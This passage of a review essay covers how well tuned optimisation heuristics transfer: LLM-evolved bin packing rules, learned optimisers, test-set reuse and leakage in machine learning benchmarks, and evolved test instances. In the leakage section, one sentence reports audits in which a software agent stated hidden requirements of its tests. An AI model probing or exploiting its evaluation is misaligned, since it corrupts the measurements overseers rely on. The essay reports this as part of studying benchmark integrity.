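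- FS1 and FS2, evolved on instances with weights spread uniformly between 20 and 100 and bins of capacity 150
- FSW, evolved on instances with weights from a Weibull distribution, which here means that most items weigh around 40, in bins of capacity 100

The other two, EoH and EoC, come from a similar system called Evolution of Heuristics and also used Weibull instances. The classical rules were best fit, first fit, next fit (which keeps only one bin open), worst fit (which picks the emptiest bin) and almost worst fit.

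The measure is *excess bins*, the percentage by which the number of bins exceeds the total weight divided by the capacity. The language models' rules do much better than best fit on new instances of the kind they were trained on. On Weibull instances with 10,000 items, FSW has 0.37% excess bins, against 4.00% for best fit. FS1's lead over best fit also carried over to three further sets with the same weights as its training instances but different numbers of items.

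The researchers then ran all ten rules on 6,064 instances in 12 datasets, 11 of them from BPPLIB. They left out two datasets whose instances match those used to evolve the rules, and shuffled the items wherever the original order would have revealed a good packing. Best fit had the lowest average excess over the suite, at 5.85%, and on all but two of the datasets. FSW had the highest average excess on every dataset. Its average over the suite was 113.21%, which means it used, on average, more than twice as many bins as the total weight would fill.

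The other language-model rules did better. FS1 came second overall and was close to best fit on most datasets, though it was never the sole best rule on any of them. FS2 came eighth but was the best rule on Scholl 1. EoC came fourth and was the best rule on the one Weibull dataset, whose parameters differ from those of EoC's training data. FSW came last on that dataset too, so training on the same family of distributions did not guarantee that a rule would transfer well.

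BPPLIB's random generator produced 3,840 of the 6,064 instances, so any count over instances mostly reflects performance on that generator's output. Weighting each dataset equally instead gives the ten Scholl Hard instances as much influence as those 3,840. FSW comes last on every dataset, so it ranks last under any weighting of them, but the middle of the ranking is less certain.

Many of the datasets were also originally designed to test solvers that see all the items in advance, and they may not resemble any real stream of items. The results are better evidence of the rules' range than of their value to a particular user. They also provide little evidence about current language models, because FunSearch used Codey, a model from Google's PaLM 2 family, which is now several generations old.

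### Would retuning help?

The rules contain fixed numbers that the design process chose, such as the thresholds in FS1. To test whether other numbers would work better, the researchers retuned each rule with an automatic tool called irace, using five new instances from the distribution on which the rule had evolved. EoC has only two such numbers, so they tried every combination and found none better than the original.

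| Rule | Test instances | Best fit | Rule as published | Rule after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS1 | Uniform weights (OR4) | 4.94% | 2.47% | 5.16% |
| FS2 | Uniform weights (OR4) | 4.94% | 3.84% | 3.97% |
| FSW | Weibull weights, 10,000 items | 4.00% | 0.37% | 0.38% |
| EoH | Weibull weights, 10,000 items | 4.00% | 0.56% | 0.56% |

Retuning barely affected three of the rules but eliminated FS1's lead over best fit. Over the whole suite, the changes ranged from a 2.50% loss for FS1 to a 0.88% gain for FSW. FS1's loss is a small case of overfitting, since five instances were evidently too few to choose its thresholds reliably.

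*Beyond the Hype* concludes that the rules are too specialised for any amount of tuning to fix. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the researchers tuned each rule on its home distribution and didn't test whether tuning it on a different distribution would make it good there.

### The map of evolved instances

The researchers also searched for instances that suit each of the ten rules. For each rule, a program started from random lists of weights and reordered the items until that rule used fewer bins than all the others. It found 100 instances for every rule except next fit, which never beat all the others. The researchers then treated each list as a time series, computed 209 features of it, kept ten of them, and drew an instance space from the 900 instances.

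On the map, the instances where language-model rules do best are mostly separate from those where classical rules do best, with some overlap in the middle. Rules evolved on uniform weights do best in a different area from rules evolved on Weibull weights, and FS1 shares its area with best fit. This fits the view that the rules are specialised. But even FSW beats every other rule on 100 instances, so having its own region is weak evidence that a rule is useful.

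Each rule then packed the 800 instances that other rules had won. The table shows how often it came within 1% of the winning number of bins on those instances, and on the instances it did not win in the 12 datasets.

| Rule | Evolved instances | Instances in the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| FS1 | 20% | 30% |
| Best fit | 12% | 40% |
| EoC | 10% | 13% |
| FSW | 0% | 0.07% |

Judged on the evolved instances alone, FS2 looks like the best generalist and best fit ranks only third. This is probably because every evolved instance draws its weights uniformly from 20 to 100, the distribution on which FS1 and FS2 had evolved. The map varies the order of the items but not the mix of weights, so it barely covers the difference that matters most for these rules.

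### Why the rules win at home

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found that FS1's eleven conditions amount to a simple rule. If some bin would have at most 7 units left after taking the item, FS1 uses that bin, preferring a tighter fit. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be a new one, so it never leaves a gap between those two values.

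Suppose a bin has 60 units free and an item of weight 45 arrives. Best fit may put it there, leaving 15 units that can never be used because no item weighs less than 20. FS1 puts the item elsewhere and keeps the 60 units for a later item of weight 53 to 60. About one item in ten has such a weight, so the wait is usually short if many items are still to come, but if few are, FS1 ends up with half-empty bins.

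The data are consistent with this explanation. On instances with 500 items, FS1 uses about 2.0% fewer bins than best fit on average, but with fewer than 90 items best fit is better. FSW follows a similar principle. It opens a new bin when the best alternative would leave less than about 20 units free. This threshold doesn't appear in its code, and Herrmann and Pallez found it only by recording the rule's decisions. Both rules depend on a long stream of items, few of them very small. FSW evolved on instances with 5,000 items, while most BPPLIB instances have far fewer, so instance size probably explains part of its failure.

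Herrmann and Pallez turned the principle into a rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. An item goes into the tightest bin that would have at most *a* units left. If there is none, a classical rule such as first fit chooses among the bins that would have more than *b* units left. If there are none of those either, the item goes into a new bin. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, this used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 on FS1's own distribution. With *a* = 1, *b* = 21 and worst fit as the classical rule, it beat FSW on FSW's distribution by 0.12%. Finding the thresholds took minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed a very large number of queries to a language model.

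They also tested other uniform and Weibull distributions, choosing new thresholds for each, and the best version of their rule beat both the classical and the language-model rules. Like FS1, it needs a long stream with few small items. Otherwise, it can use up to c/(c − b) times the optimal number of bins, where c is the bin capacity. With c = 100 and b = 21, that is up to about 27% more than the optimal number.

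The comparison on new distributions was uneven, because the researchers adjusted their thresholds to each distribution but left FS1 and FSW unchanged. They point out that with fixed thresholds their rule is as specialised as FSW. The result shows that the idea carries over if someone retunes it, whereas the original code did not carry over. It also suggests that the training instances were fairly easy, much as Gent complained of the open bin packing instances in the 1990s. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on these distributions, so when FunSearch beat best fit on them, it beat a general rule that nobody had adapted to the task.

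### Optimisers that learn from a few functions

In some recent optimisers, a neural network adjusts the settings of an ordinary optimiser during the search. The developers train the network on a set of functions and hope it will work on others. *MetaBox-v2* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such learned optimisers with five conventional ones. The learned ones were trained on eight BBOB functions with ten variables, and all 20 were tested on the other 16 functions.

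Learned optimisers had the best results on 14 of the 16 functions, though the winner varied by function. By average rank, the top three were the learned optimisers LDE, DEDDQN and RLDAS. SHADE, which needs no training, came fourth, ahead of the other twelve learned optimisers.

Ma and colleagues then ran the same trained optimisers on four other suites, covering noisy BBOB functions with 30 variables, protein docking, flight paths for drones and the tuning of machine-learning programs. Conventional optimisers such as SHADE performed well across the suites, while the performance of nearly all the learned ones varied a lot. DEDDQN, which had come second on the BBOB functions, did badly on the protein problems, and they suspect overfitting was the cause.

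Some of the change may instead come from the length of the runs. The BBOB runs allowed 20,000 evaluations, while the protein, drone and machine-learning runs allowed 2,000 to 2,500. A network that had learned to pace a long search would be at a disadvantage in a short one on any function. The loss to the user is the same either way, but if run length is the cause, training with fewer evaluations might be enough to fix it.

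Ma and colleagues applied learned optimisers trained on ten-variable functions to the control of a simulated ant-like robot, a task with between 4,328 and 6,440 variables. GLEET did as well as CMA-ES or better, although it had come only sixth on the BBOB functions. LDE, which had come first, got sharply worse as the number of variables grew. Ma and colleagues link the difference to the type of neural network, but this is only a plausible guess because they tested a handful of optimisers on three versions of one robot task.

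Their study also shows how a measure of transfer can mislead. They score each optimiser by exp(m), where m is the average relative change in performance from the training suite to the others. Suppose one optimiser's performance is 0.9 on the training suite and 0.6 on the others, while another's is 0.3 on every suite. The first gets a transfer score of exp(−1/3) ≈ 0.72 and the second gets exp(0) = 1, although the first performs twice as well on the other suites. Two of the weakest optimisers in the study, GLHF and LES, got the highest transfer scores. Stable performance is of little use unless the method also outperforms a conventional competitor.

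### When is specialisation the aim?

FSW would suit someone who packs thousands of items a day with weights from its Weibull distribution. They would need about 3.5% fewer bins than with best fit, and its performance on Schwerin 1 wouldn't matter to them. Specialisation becomes a fault when people present the result as an advance on the whole problem, or when the user's instances differ from the training instances without anyone noticing. The Weibull result would have been uncontroversial as a claim about one distribution, although a two-threshold rule does slightly better there.

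The choice of training instances largely determines whether a tuned method is specialised or general. Brownlee, Woodward and Veerapen (2018), in *Relating Training Instances to Automatic Design of Algorithms for Bin Packing*, evolved packing rules without a language model, by combining simple operations such as adding and taking a maximum. They evolved 30 rules for each of many published datasets and ran every rule on all 3,581 instances. Training sets with similar instances produced highly specialised rules, while those with widely spread features produced rules that worked on most of the other sets. Because the comparison focused on the 1,243 instances where an evolved rule could improve on best fit, it does not show that the more general rules are better than best fit overall.

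A developer can also build several specialised rules at once. In *Beyond Average Performance*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise systems like FunSearch for optimising average performance, which favours the most common or easiest kinds of instance. Their system, DyCA, evolves separate rules for each group of instances. It groups instances by how the rules written so far perform on them, so it needs no instance features. It also keeps a shared pool of complementary rules, chosen so that every group counts equally.

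Equal weighting can change which rule a system keeps. In an invented example, one new rule improves 100 instances in a group of 200 by 0.01 each, and another improves 20 instances in a group of 40 by 0.02 each. The gains sum to 1.0 and 0.4, so an ordinary system would keep the first rule. DyCA would divide each sum by the size of its group, giving 0.005 and 0.01, and keep the second.

Hu and colleagues tested DyCA on routing, bin packing and a simulated lunar landing, with training instances from several distributions. The groups it found for bin packing matched the true distributions closely, although the system had no access to the distribution labels. On a vehicle routing problem, turning the grouping off made the average result 12.5% worse, and grouping at random made it 9.9% worse.

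The lead also carried over to public libraries that were not used in the design. The table compares DyCA with EoH-S, an earlier system that also produces a pool of complementary rules. The figures are average gaps, relative to a strong solver for the routing problems and a lower bound for bin packing.

| Problem | DyCA, own test set | EoH-S, own test set | DyCA, public library | EoH-S, public library |
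|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | 13.6% | 14.9% | 24.5% | 27.7% |
| Travelling salesman | 7.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| Online bin packing | 2.3% | 2.3% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

All the gaps are larger on the public libraries, as expected if those instances are harder or less familiar, but DyCA keeps its lead on the routing problems and a very small lead on bin packing. This is fairly good evidence that its advantage over similar systems transfers. It is weaker evidence for the value of the rules, because the comparison on the public libraries includes no classical heuristic. Best fit would be the most useful one to include, since it beat most language-model rules on BPPLIB instances.

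A pool's score uses the best rule for each instance, but some users can't identify that rule in time. A delivery company can run ten routing rules on tomorrow's orders and use the shortest route. An online packer has to put each item into a bin before the next one arrives, so it learns which rule would have been best only after the bins are full. How much the packer gains from a set of specialised rules therefore depends on how well it can recognise early which kind of stream is coming in.

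## How does this compare with test-set reuse in machine learning?

Machine learning researchers also tune repeatedly against shared benchmarks, on a larger scale. For years, thousands of them developed image classifiers using a few image collections whose test labels anyone could download. They have a theory of the harm this could do, and when they later measured the harm, they found it was small. How far that finding applies to optimisation depends on what the two kinds of test have in common.

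### The holdout method

Suppose a developer has 60,000 labelled photographs and wants a program that names the object in a photograph. In the *holdout method*, the developer sets aside some of them at random, say 10,000, as the test set (or holdout set) and trains the program on the rest. The program's accuracy on the test set estimates its accuracy on all photographs from the same source, much as a poll of 10,000 voters estimates the opinion of the electorate.

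Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound on the error of such estimates. If somebody chooses k programs without looking at the test set, the probability that at least one of their test scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test items. The factor k is there because each program is another chance for an unlucky sample. Setting the expression equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

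ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of the truth. For δ = 0.05, the margins in percentage points are:

| Programs chosen in advance | 10,000 test items | 24 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 60 |

Because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of programs, going from one program to a million only about doubles it. The number of test items affects it much more. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand items, so there is little concern as long as people design all their programs before scoring any.

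The second column uses 24 items because BBOB has 24 functions. The bound covers any score between 0 and 1, so it would apply to the share of functions that an algorithm solves, provided the functions were random draws from some larger population. Their designers picked each one deliberately, so even a margin of 47 points has no basis there. (The margins are also worst cases. Two algorithms that run on the same items share much of their luck, so the difference between their scores is usually more reliable than either score.)

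### How looking at the scores weakens the guarantee

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that one should ideally keep the test set in a "vault" and bring it out only at the end. Picking the best of 1,000 programs inflates the winner's score, but the bound allows for this because it covers all 1,000 at once. The serious problem arises when the developer uses a score to write the next program, because the later programs then depend on the test set and the bound no longer applies to them.

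One can still get a guarantee by counting every program that the developer might have written. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a score on n items can take n + 1 values, and the developer might react differently to each. Over k rounds, that makes up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible programs. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to k, so the margin grows roughly as √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n). For 1,000 rounds and 10,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.32, or 32 points before any constant factors, which is too wide to be useful.

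Blum and Hardt show that a determined cheat can achieve this kind of growth when the task is to guess hidden yes-or-no labels. The cheat submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits a final list that takes the majority vote of the kept lists at each position. With 4,000 labels, a random list typically scores within about a percentage point of 50%, and the kept lists average about 50.6%. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so after 1,000 random lists the final one should score about 61%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the final list did no better than chance on 8,000 further labels that were not used in the scoring.

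Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, got a similar result without any cheating. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label, all random noise. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each on the holdout data, kept those that passed, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, while its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each attribute on fresh data is sensible, but the analyst then used the same holdout set for the final score, which inflated it.

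### Two ways to ration information

Both groups proposed ways to reuse a test set while limiting what people learn from it. Hardt (2015) justifies this approach in *The reusable holdout* by arguing that attempts to restrict what data scientists do are likely to fail, so it is better to make their usual way of working safe.

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues places a procedure called Thresholdout between the developer and the holdout data. The developer can do anything with the training data. For each question about a program's accuracy, the procedure does the following:

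1. It computes the accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (4 points in the experiment, plus a little random noise), it returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two agree.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

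The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than about n². On the random data, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting and gave an estimate accurate to within its 4-point tolerance. When 20 of the attributes were weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for competitions with a public ranking, publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the step is 1 point and a team's best error rate is 30%. A submission with an error of 29.5% leaves the displayed score at 30%, so the team can't tell whether its change helped a little or hurt. A submission with an error of 28.2% changes the displayed score to 28%, rounded to the nearest point. Submitting random lists, as in the cheat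 above, now gives a team almost no information, because few of them beat the best score by enough.

The worst-case error of the Ladder grows as the cube root of ln(kn)/n. This guarantee is weaker than the one for programs chosen in advance, but it still depends on the number of submissions only through the logarithm. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, but there was little overfitting in that contest to protect against.

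Blum and Hardt also conclude that researchers using a shared benchmark are already following the Ladder informally if they react only when a method clearly beats the previous best. This could be one reason why reuse does less harm than the theory allows.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) directly tested whether models had overfitted to reused test sets. They studied CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues recreated each test set as closely as they could, using the same image sources, the same labelling instructions and similar upload dates. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and ran models from a decade of research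 on them.

Every model did worse on the new test sets, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equal to about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, however. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and AlexNet, an early neural network, came 64th on both.

A fall in accuracy on a new test set can have three causes. The new sample may be unlucky, but with 10,000 images chance accounts for only about one point. The models may have become fitted to the old test images, which is *adaptive overfitting*, or the new images may differ systematically from the old ones, which is *distribution shift*. To separate the last two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with later ones. Later models had had more time to adapt to the test set, so if adaptive overfitting were the cause,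 they should have lost more accuracy, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet, the multiplier was 1.11.

An experiment with the labelling showed how little it takes to shift a distribution. For each candidate photograph, Recht and colleagues measured what share of paid workers agreed that it showed the named object. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

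| How they chose the images | Average agreement | Change in mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the agreement rates of the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Agreement of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed the average by 14 points, about as much as the range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

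This design can't rule out adaptive overfitting entirely. Recht and colleagues point out that it might have affected every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking unchanged. Ruling that out requires old and new test items from exactly the same distribution, which Kaggle has. It splits each contest's test set at random into a public part, which determines the ranking during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which items are in which part.

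*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public with private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Thirty-four of them were scored on plain accuracy. The largest of these had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores were almost the same. In most of the 34, the average difference was within 2 points and was as likely to be negative as positive. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, typically of less than a point.

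Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, and all five had something wrong with the test data. One did not have a random split, one had only 90 public items, and two had only 100 and 209 private items. The fifth had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, though they call for a broader study before anyone relies on that number.

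These results contradicted what most people expected. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were "deeply surprised" by them.

### Why did the rankings hold?

Mania and colleagues offer one explanation: models resemble each other. They measured how often pairs of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on the same image. Pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% their accuracies would imply if their errors were unrelated. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

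If two models agree on 99% of the test images, their scores can't differ by more than one percentage point, so a test set that happens to overstate one model's accuracy will overstate the other's nearly as much. The standard bound, which ignores similarity, allows about 257,000 models to be tested on 50,000 images before one score is likely to be off by more than a point. Accounting for the measured similarity allows about four times as many, and a stronger assumption about how the errors overlap raises the number to about 100 million. Similarity was also very high among models from automated searches, including one that chose new designs based on earlier results.

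Recht and colleagues sketch another reason, in which every image has a difficulty τ and every model has a skill s. The model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

With σ = 1 and μ = 0, models with skills 2 and 1 score 92.1% and 76.0%. On a harder test with μ = 0.5, they score 85.6% and 63.8%. Both scores fall and the better model's lead grows from 16 to 22 points, the same pattern as on the new test sets. The ranking can't change, however hard or varied the images become, because the models differ only in skill.

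The sketch also slightly weakens one of the original arguments. If a harder test widens leads by itself, it could hide a modest loss from adaptive overfitting among the later models. The Kaggle evidence doesn't have this weakness, because the two parts of each test set were usually equally hard.

In the most direct experiment, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on test data, which is normally forbidden. They used eight models on each of five benchmarks. For each model they ran 30 trials, training it with 30 random settings in each trial, for a total of 36,000 trained models. In each trial they picked one setting by its score on separate validation data and another by its score on the test set, then compared the two on the test set.

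Tuning on the test set inflated the average accuracy of all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2.8 points on a small language task. When every model was tuned this way, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. When only one model was, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to compare models that were all tuned on the test set, but unfair to compare one such model with rivals that were not.

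But they tried settings at random, and a search that learns from earlier scores might overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies a related failure, in which longer tuning ends with a setting that does worse on new data than one found earlier. This happened in about 40% of the tuning runs it examined.

### What changed with language models

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both of the 2015 remedies, reviewed this history in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of machine learning benchmarks. His strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it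 from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. They are trained on huge collections of web text, so nobody outside the company that built a model knows how much of a test was in its training data. A worse model may therefore score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model briefly on the same material for the task before testing it, which equalises the preparation.

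A second difficulty is that benchmarks for language models combine many tasks into one ranking, so adding weak models can change the order of the strongest. Comparing optimisers by mean rank has the same problem. Suppose optimiser A beats B on two of three functions. A's mean rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33, and B's is 1.67. Now add two weak optimisers that rank below both on the first two functions but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2, while B's mean stays at 1.67. B is now ahead, although neither A's nor B's results have changed.

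Evidence has accumulated that test questions leak into training data. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a finding from the report on the language model LLaMA 2 that training text contained traces of over 16% of the questions in MMLU, a popular set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public models on 20 benchmarks by giving them a few test examples and letting them continue the text. Some wrote out other complete test questions, with options and answers. The paper also cites audits in which a software agent stated hidden requirements of its tests in 23% of attempts, while its predecessor never did.

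The same paper proposes a corrected score that counts every leaked question as wrong. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 60 of those had leaked, its score drops from 70% to 64%. This correction may be too severe, because the model might have answered some of the 60 correctly without the leak.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) reports that leaks inflate some models' scores more than others, but that this need not change their ranking. Leaks are still more likely to change a ranking than ordinary test-set reuse, because they can benefit models so unequally. The ImageNet models had all had years of similar exposure to the same test, whereas leaks can resemble the case where only one model was tuned on the test set.

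Selective submission can also create an unequal advantage. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best. In its simulation, this allowed a weaker family of models to overtake a stronger one. As an invented example, suppose a company's versions average 1,200 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a rival submits a single model worth 1,210. The best of ten versions will score about 1,215 on average. Its higher rank may be justified if the versions really differ in quality, but if they differ only through luck in the voting, the lead will disappear with new votes.

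*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also quotes the same study's finding that the site showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The makers of proprietary models therefore got more data about what the site's voters like.

### Which lessons carry over to optimisation?

| | Image benchmarks and Kaggle | Optimisation suites |
|---|---|---|
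| Sampling | Random draws from a large pool, or close to it | Instances from earlier papers, generators or a designer's choice |
| Size | Usually 10,000 items or more | 24 functions in BBOB, 6,195 instances in BPPLIB |
| Secrecy | Kaggle hides the answers, but image benchmarks are public | Usually public, often with the generator or formula |
| Number of attempts | Up to 35,247 submissions in one of the Kaggle contests | Mostly unrecorded, and very large for automated design |
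| Known answers | One correct label for each item | Often the best value, and sometimes a solution |
| Repeated selection | Mainly of models | Of algorithms and, in many suites, of instances |

The holdout guarantee applies in full when the target is a random generator, because anyone can draw new instances from exactly the same distribution. Optimisation has an advantage here over image classification, where even a careful replication shifted the distribution. For a library compiled from old papers, the theory gives no guarantee, even for one algorithm that nobody has tuned on it.

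The number of instances in a benchmark can overstate its effective size. BBOB has 24 functions, and 500 versions of each would make 12,000 instances, more than the minimum Roelofs and colleagues suggest. But this would be like the contest with thousands of recordings from seven people, because the effective size for predicting performance on new kinds of function is closer to 24. The same applies to BPPLIB, where many instances come from a few families.

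Thresholdout and the Ladder need someone to hold the test data and control the feedback developers get, so they can't protect a suite that anyone can download. The theory also assumes that developers learn about the test only through scores, but optimisation researchers can read the instances themselves. Da Silva and colleagues' solvers for the AI and ANI classes show how much that can reveal. A developer can still apply the Ladder's rule privately and ignore any improvement that is within the noise.

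The reassuring results come mostly from models submitted by hand and from random search. An evolutionary system such as FunSearch relies much more on past scores. Even so, distribution shift harmed its packing rules more than reuse of the training instances did, as in image classification. Fregonara and colleagues' finding carries over most directly, and it supports the Dagstuhl seminar's recommendation to tune old and new algorithms with equal effort. It also suggests that a tuned new algorithm's lead of a point or two over untuned competitors means little.

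Scoring is much less ambiguous in optimisation than in machine learning, because a computer can check whether a packing is valid and count its bins, with no dispute about labels. However, researchers can build knowledge of an answer into a method without anyone noticing, for example by making it favour the centre of the search box when the optimum is there. Checking for this by moving the optimum or drawing a new instance takes far less work than collecting and labelling new photographs.

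The image benchmarks stayed fixed while researchers selected models on them. In optimisation suites that grow through publication, the instances are selected too, as Hooker warned, and the theory of adaptive overfitting doesn't cover that. The closest evidence is the labelling experiment, where choosing different photographs from the same pool changed accuracy by 14 points.

In image classification, such a shift barely changed the ranking of models, because one quality accounted for most of the differences between them. Optimisation algorithms often have different strengths, as BELOV and VPSOLVER did on bin packing, and a single skill score cannot describe two such solvers. The stable rankings on ImageNet are therefore a poor guide to how solver rankings will respond when the mix of instances in an optimisation suite changes, even without overfitting.

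## Can a narrow suite be repaired?

When solvers have different strengths, the mix of instances can decide which one wins, so gaps in a suite are worth filling. Researchers can make new instances, choose better from those they have, or collect more from real use. Most work has gone into making new ones, and researchers can now place an instance almost anywhere on a map of the instance space. The added instances have changed some conclusions about algorithms, but seldom which algorithm wins overall.

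### Evolving instances towards a chosen point

A genetic algorithm can evolve test instances as well as solutions. *Evolving Hard Instances for Graph Colouring Problems* (Bowly, 2013) did this with graphs of 50 points. The program stored each graph as a string of 1,225 zeros and ones, one for each possible link. To combine two graphs, it split the points into two groups. One child took the links within each group from one parent and the links between the groups from the other. This preserves tightly linked groups, which strongly affect colouring.

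The score rewarded graphs that were hard for one heuristic and had a feature close to a target value:

score = N(F; μ, σ) × e^(0.4d)

F is the graph's feature value, such as its density, and N is a bell curve that peaks at the target μ and has width σ. The number d is how many more colours the chosen heuristic needs than its rival. One extra colour raises the score by about 49%, so a graph that missed the target density by 0.15 could score as well as one that hit it, if its d was one higher.

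The two heuristics were DSATUR and MAXIS, which repeatedly gives one colour to the largest set of unlinked vertices it can find. On a map of two features, a straight line separated the graphs that were hard for DSATUR from those that were hard for MAXIS, with an error below 10%. Bowly then aimed at 12 points on the map and searched for exceptions, such as graphs that were hard for DSATUR but fell on the MAXIS side of the line. The search found exceptions for both heuristics, though they were fewer and less extreme further from the line. The rule had looked reliable on the first batch only because nobody had searched for counterexamples. For graphs with 100 vertices, the two kinds still separated, but at different feature values.

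The experiments also show how easily a search of this kind narrows. When Bowly let the two best graphs survive unchanged in every generation, the program found harder graphs, but near-copies of them took over the population. Without that rule the graphs were easier but more varied, and Bowly chose the more varied graphs. Muñoz and Smith-Miles saw similar crowding when they evolved continuous functions only to separate two algorithms. Most of those functions landed in one part of the area that BBOB already covers.

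### Did filling the knapsack map change anything?

The 1,300 evolved knapsack instances came from two kinds of search, both aimed at the same 26 target points. In one, the genetic algorithm changed the item profits directly. Letting everything vary worked badly, so Smith-Miles and colleagues fixed the weights at the integers from 1 to 1,000. They combined each list of profits with ten capacities, from 5% to 95% of the total weight, and scored the list by the distance from the target to the nearest of the ten resulting instances.

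In the other search, the genetic algorithm tuned the parameters of four generators, each based on an existing class. For the spanner class, for example, it could change the weights and profits of the two small items from which all the others derive. Each of the five approaches produced 260 instances.

| Source of the evolved instances | Where they landed on the first map | COMBO (ms) | MINKNAP (ms) |
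|---|---|---|---|
| Profits evolved directly | Mostly areas that already had instances | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Cubic-curve generator | Middle and right, with a small extension | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Multiple strongly correlated generator | Left, with a small extension | 1.31 | 4.24 |
| Profit ceiling generator | Lower left only | 6.57 | 12.12 |
| Spanner generator | Left, extending the bottom corner | 2.15 | 1.90 |

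COMBO is faster on four of the five groups, by factors of 1.5 to 3.2, and slightly slower on the spanner group. Its 25-fold lead on the classical strongly correlated instances does not recur in any of the groups. The new instances therefore give a better idea of how large COMBO's advantage usually is, but COMBO is still the best choice overall. The new instances are no harder on average than the original 20 classes, although the hardest took COMBO 358 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as any original instance.

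Smith-Miles and colleagues found similar features and similar patterns on the maps before and after the repair, and took this as a sign that the map had converged. This is fair evidence of convergence for these three solvers. It is weaker evidence that the suite now contains every important kind of difficulty, because all the targets were positions on a map defined by the old instances.

Repairing a suite of continuous functions can take a lot of computing time. Muñoz and Smith-Miles needed about two hours on a 16-core machine to evolve a two-variable function and about twelve hours to evolve a ten-variable one. At those rates, one such machine would need about 260 days to produce their 1,520 functions, and would spend most of that time computing features.

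The evolved functions also have no known minimum. Muñoz and Smith-Miles used the best value that any of their three algorithms found, so if all three missed the true minimum, the one that came closest still counted as successful. The evolved functions did reveal a strength of BIPOP-CMA-ES. It was at least ten times faster than both rivals on ten of the 100 ten-variable functions aimed at positions all over the map, but on none of the ten-variable BBOB functions.

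### Searching for variety and a chosen winner

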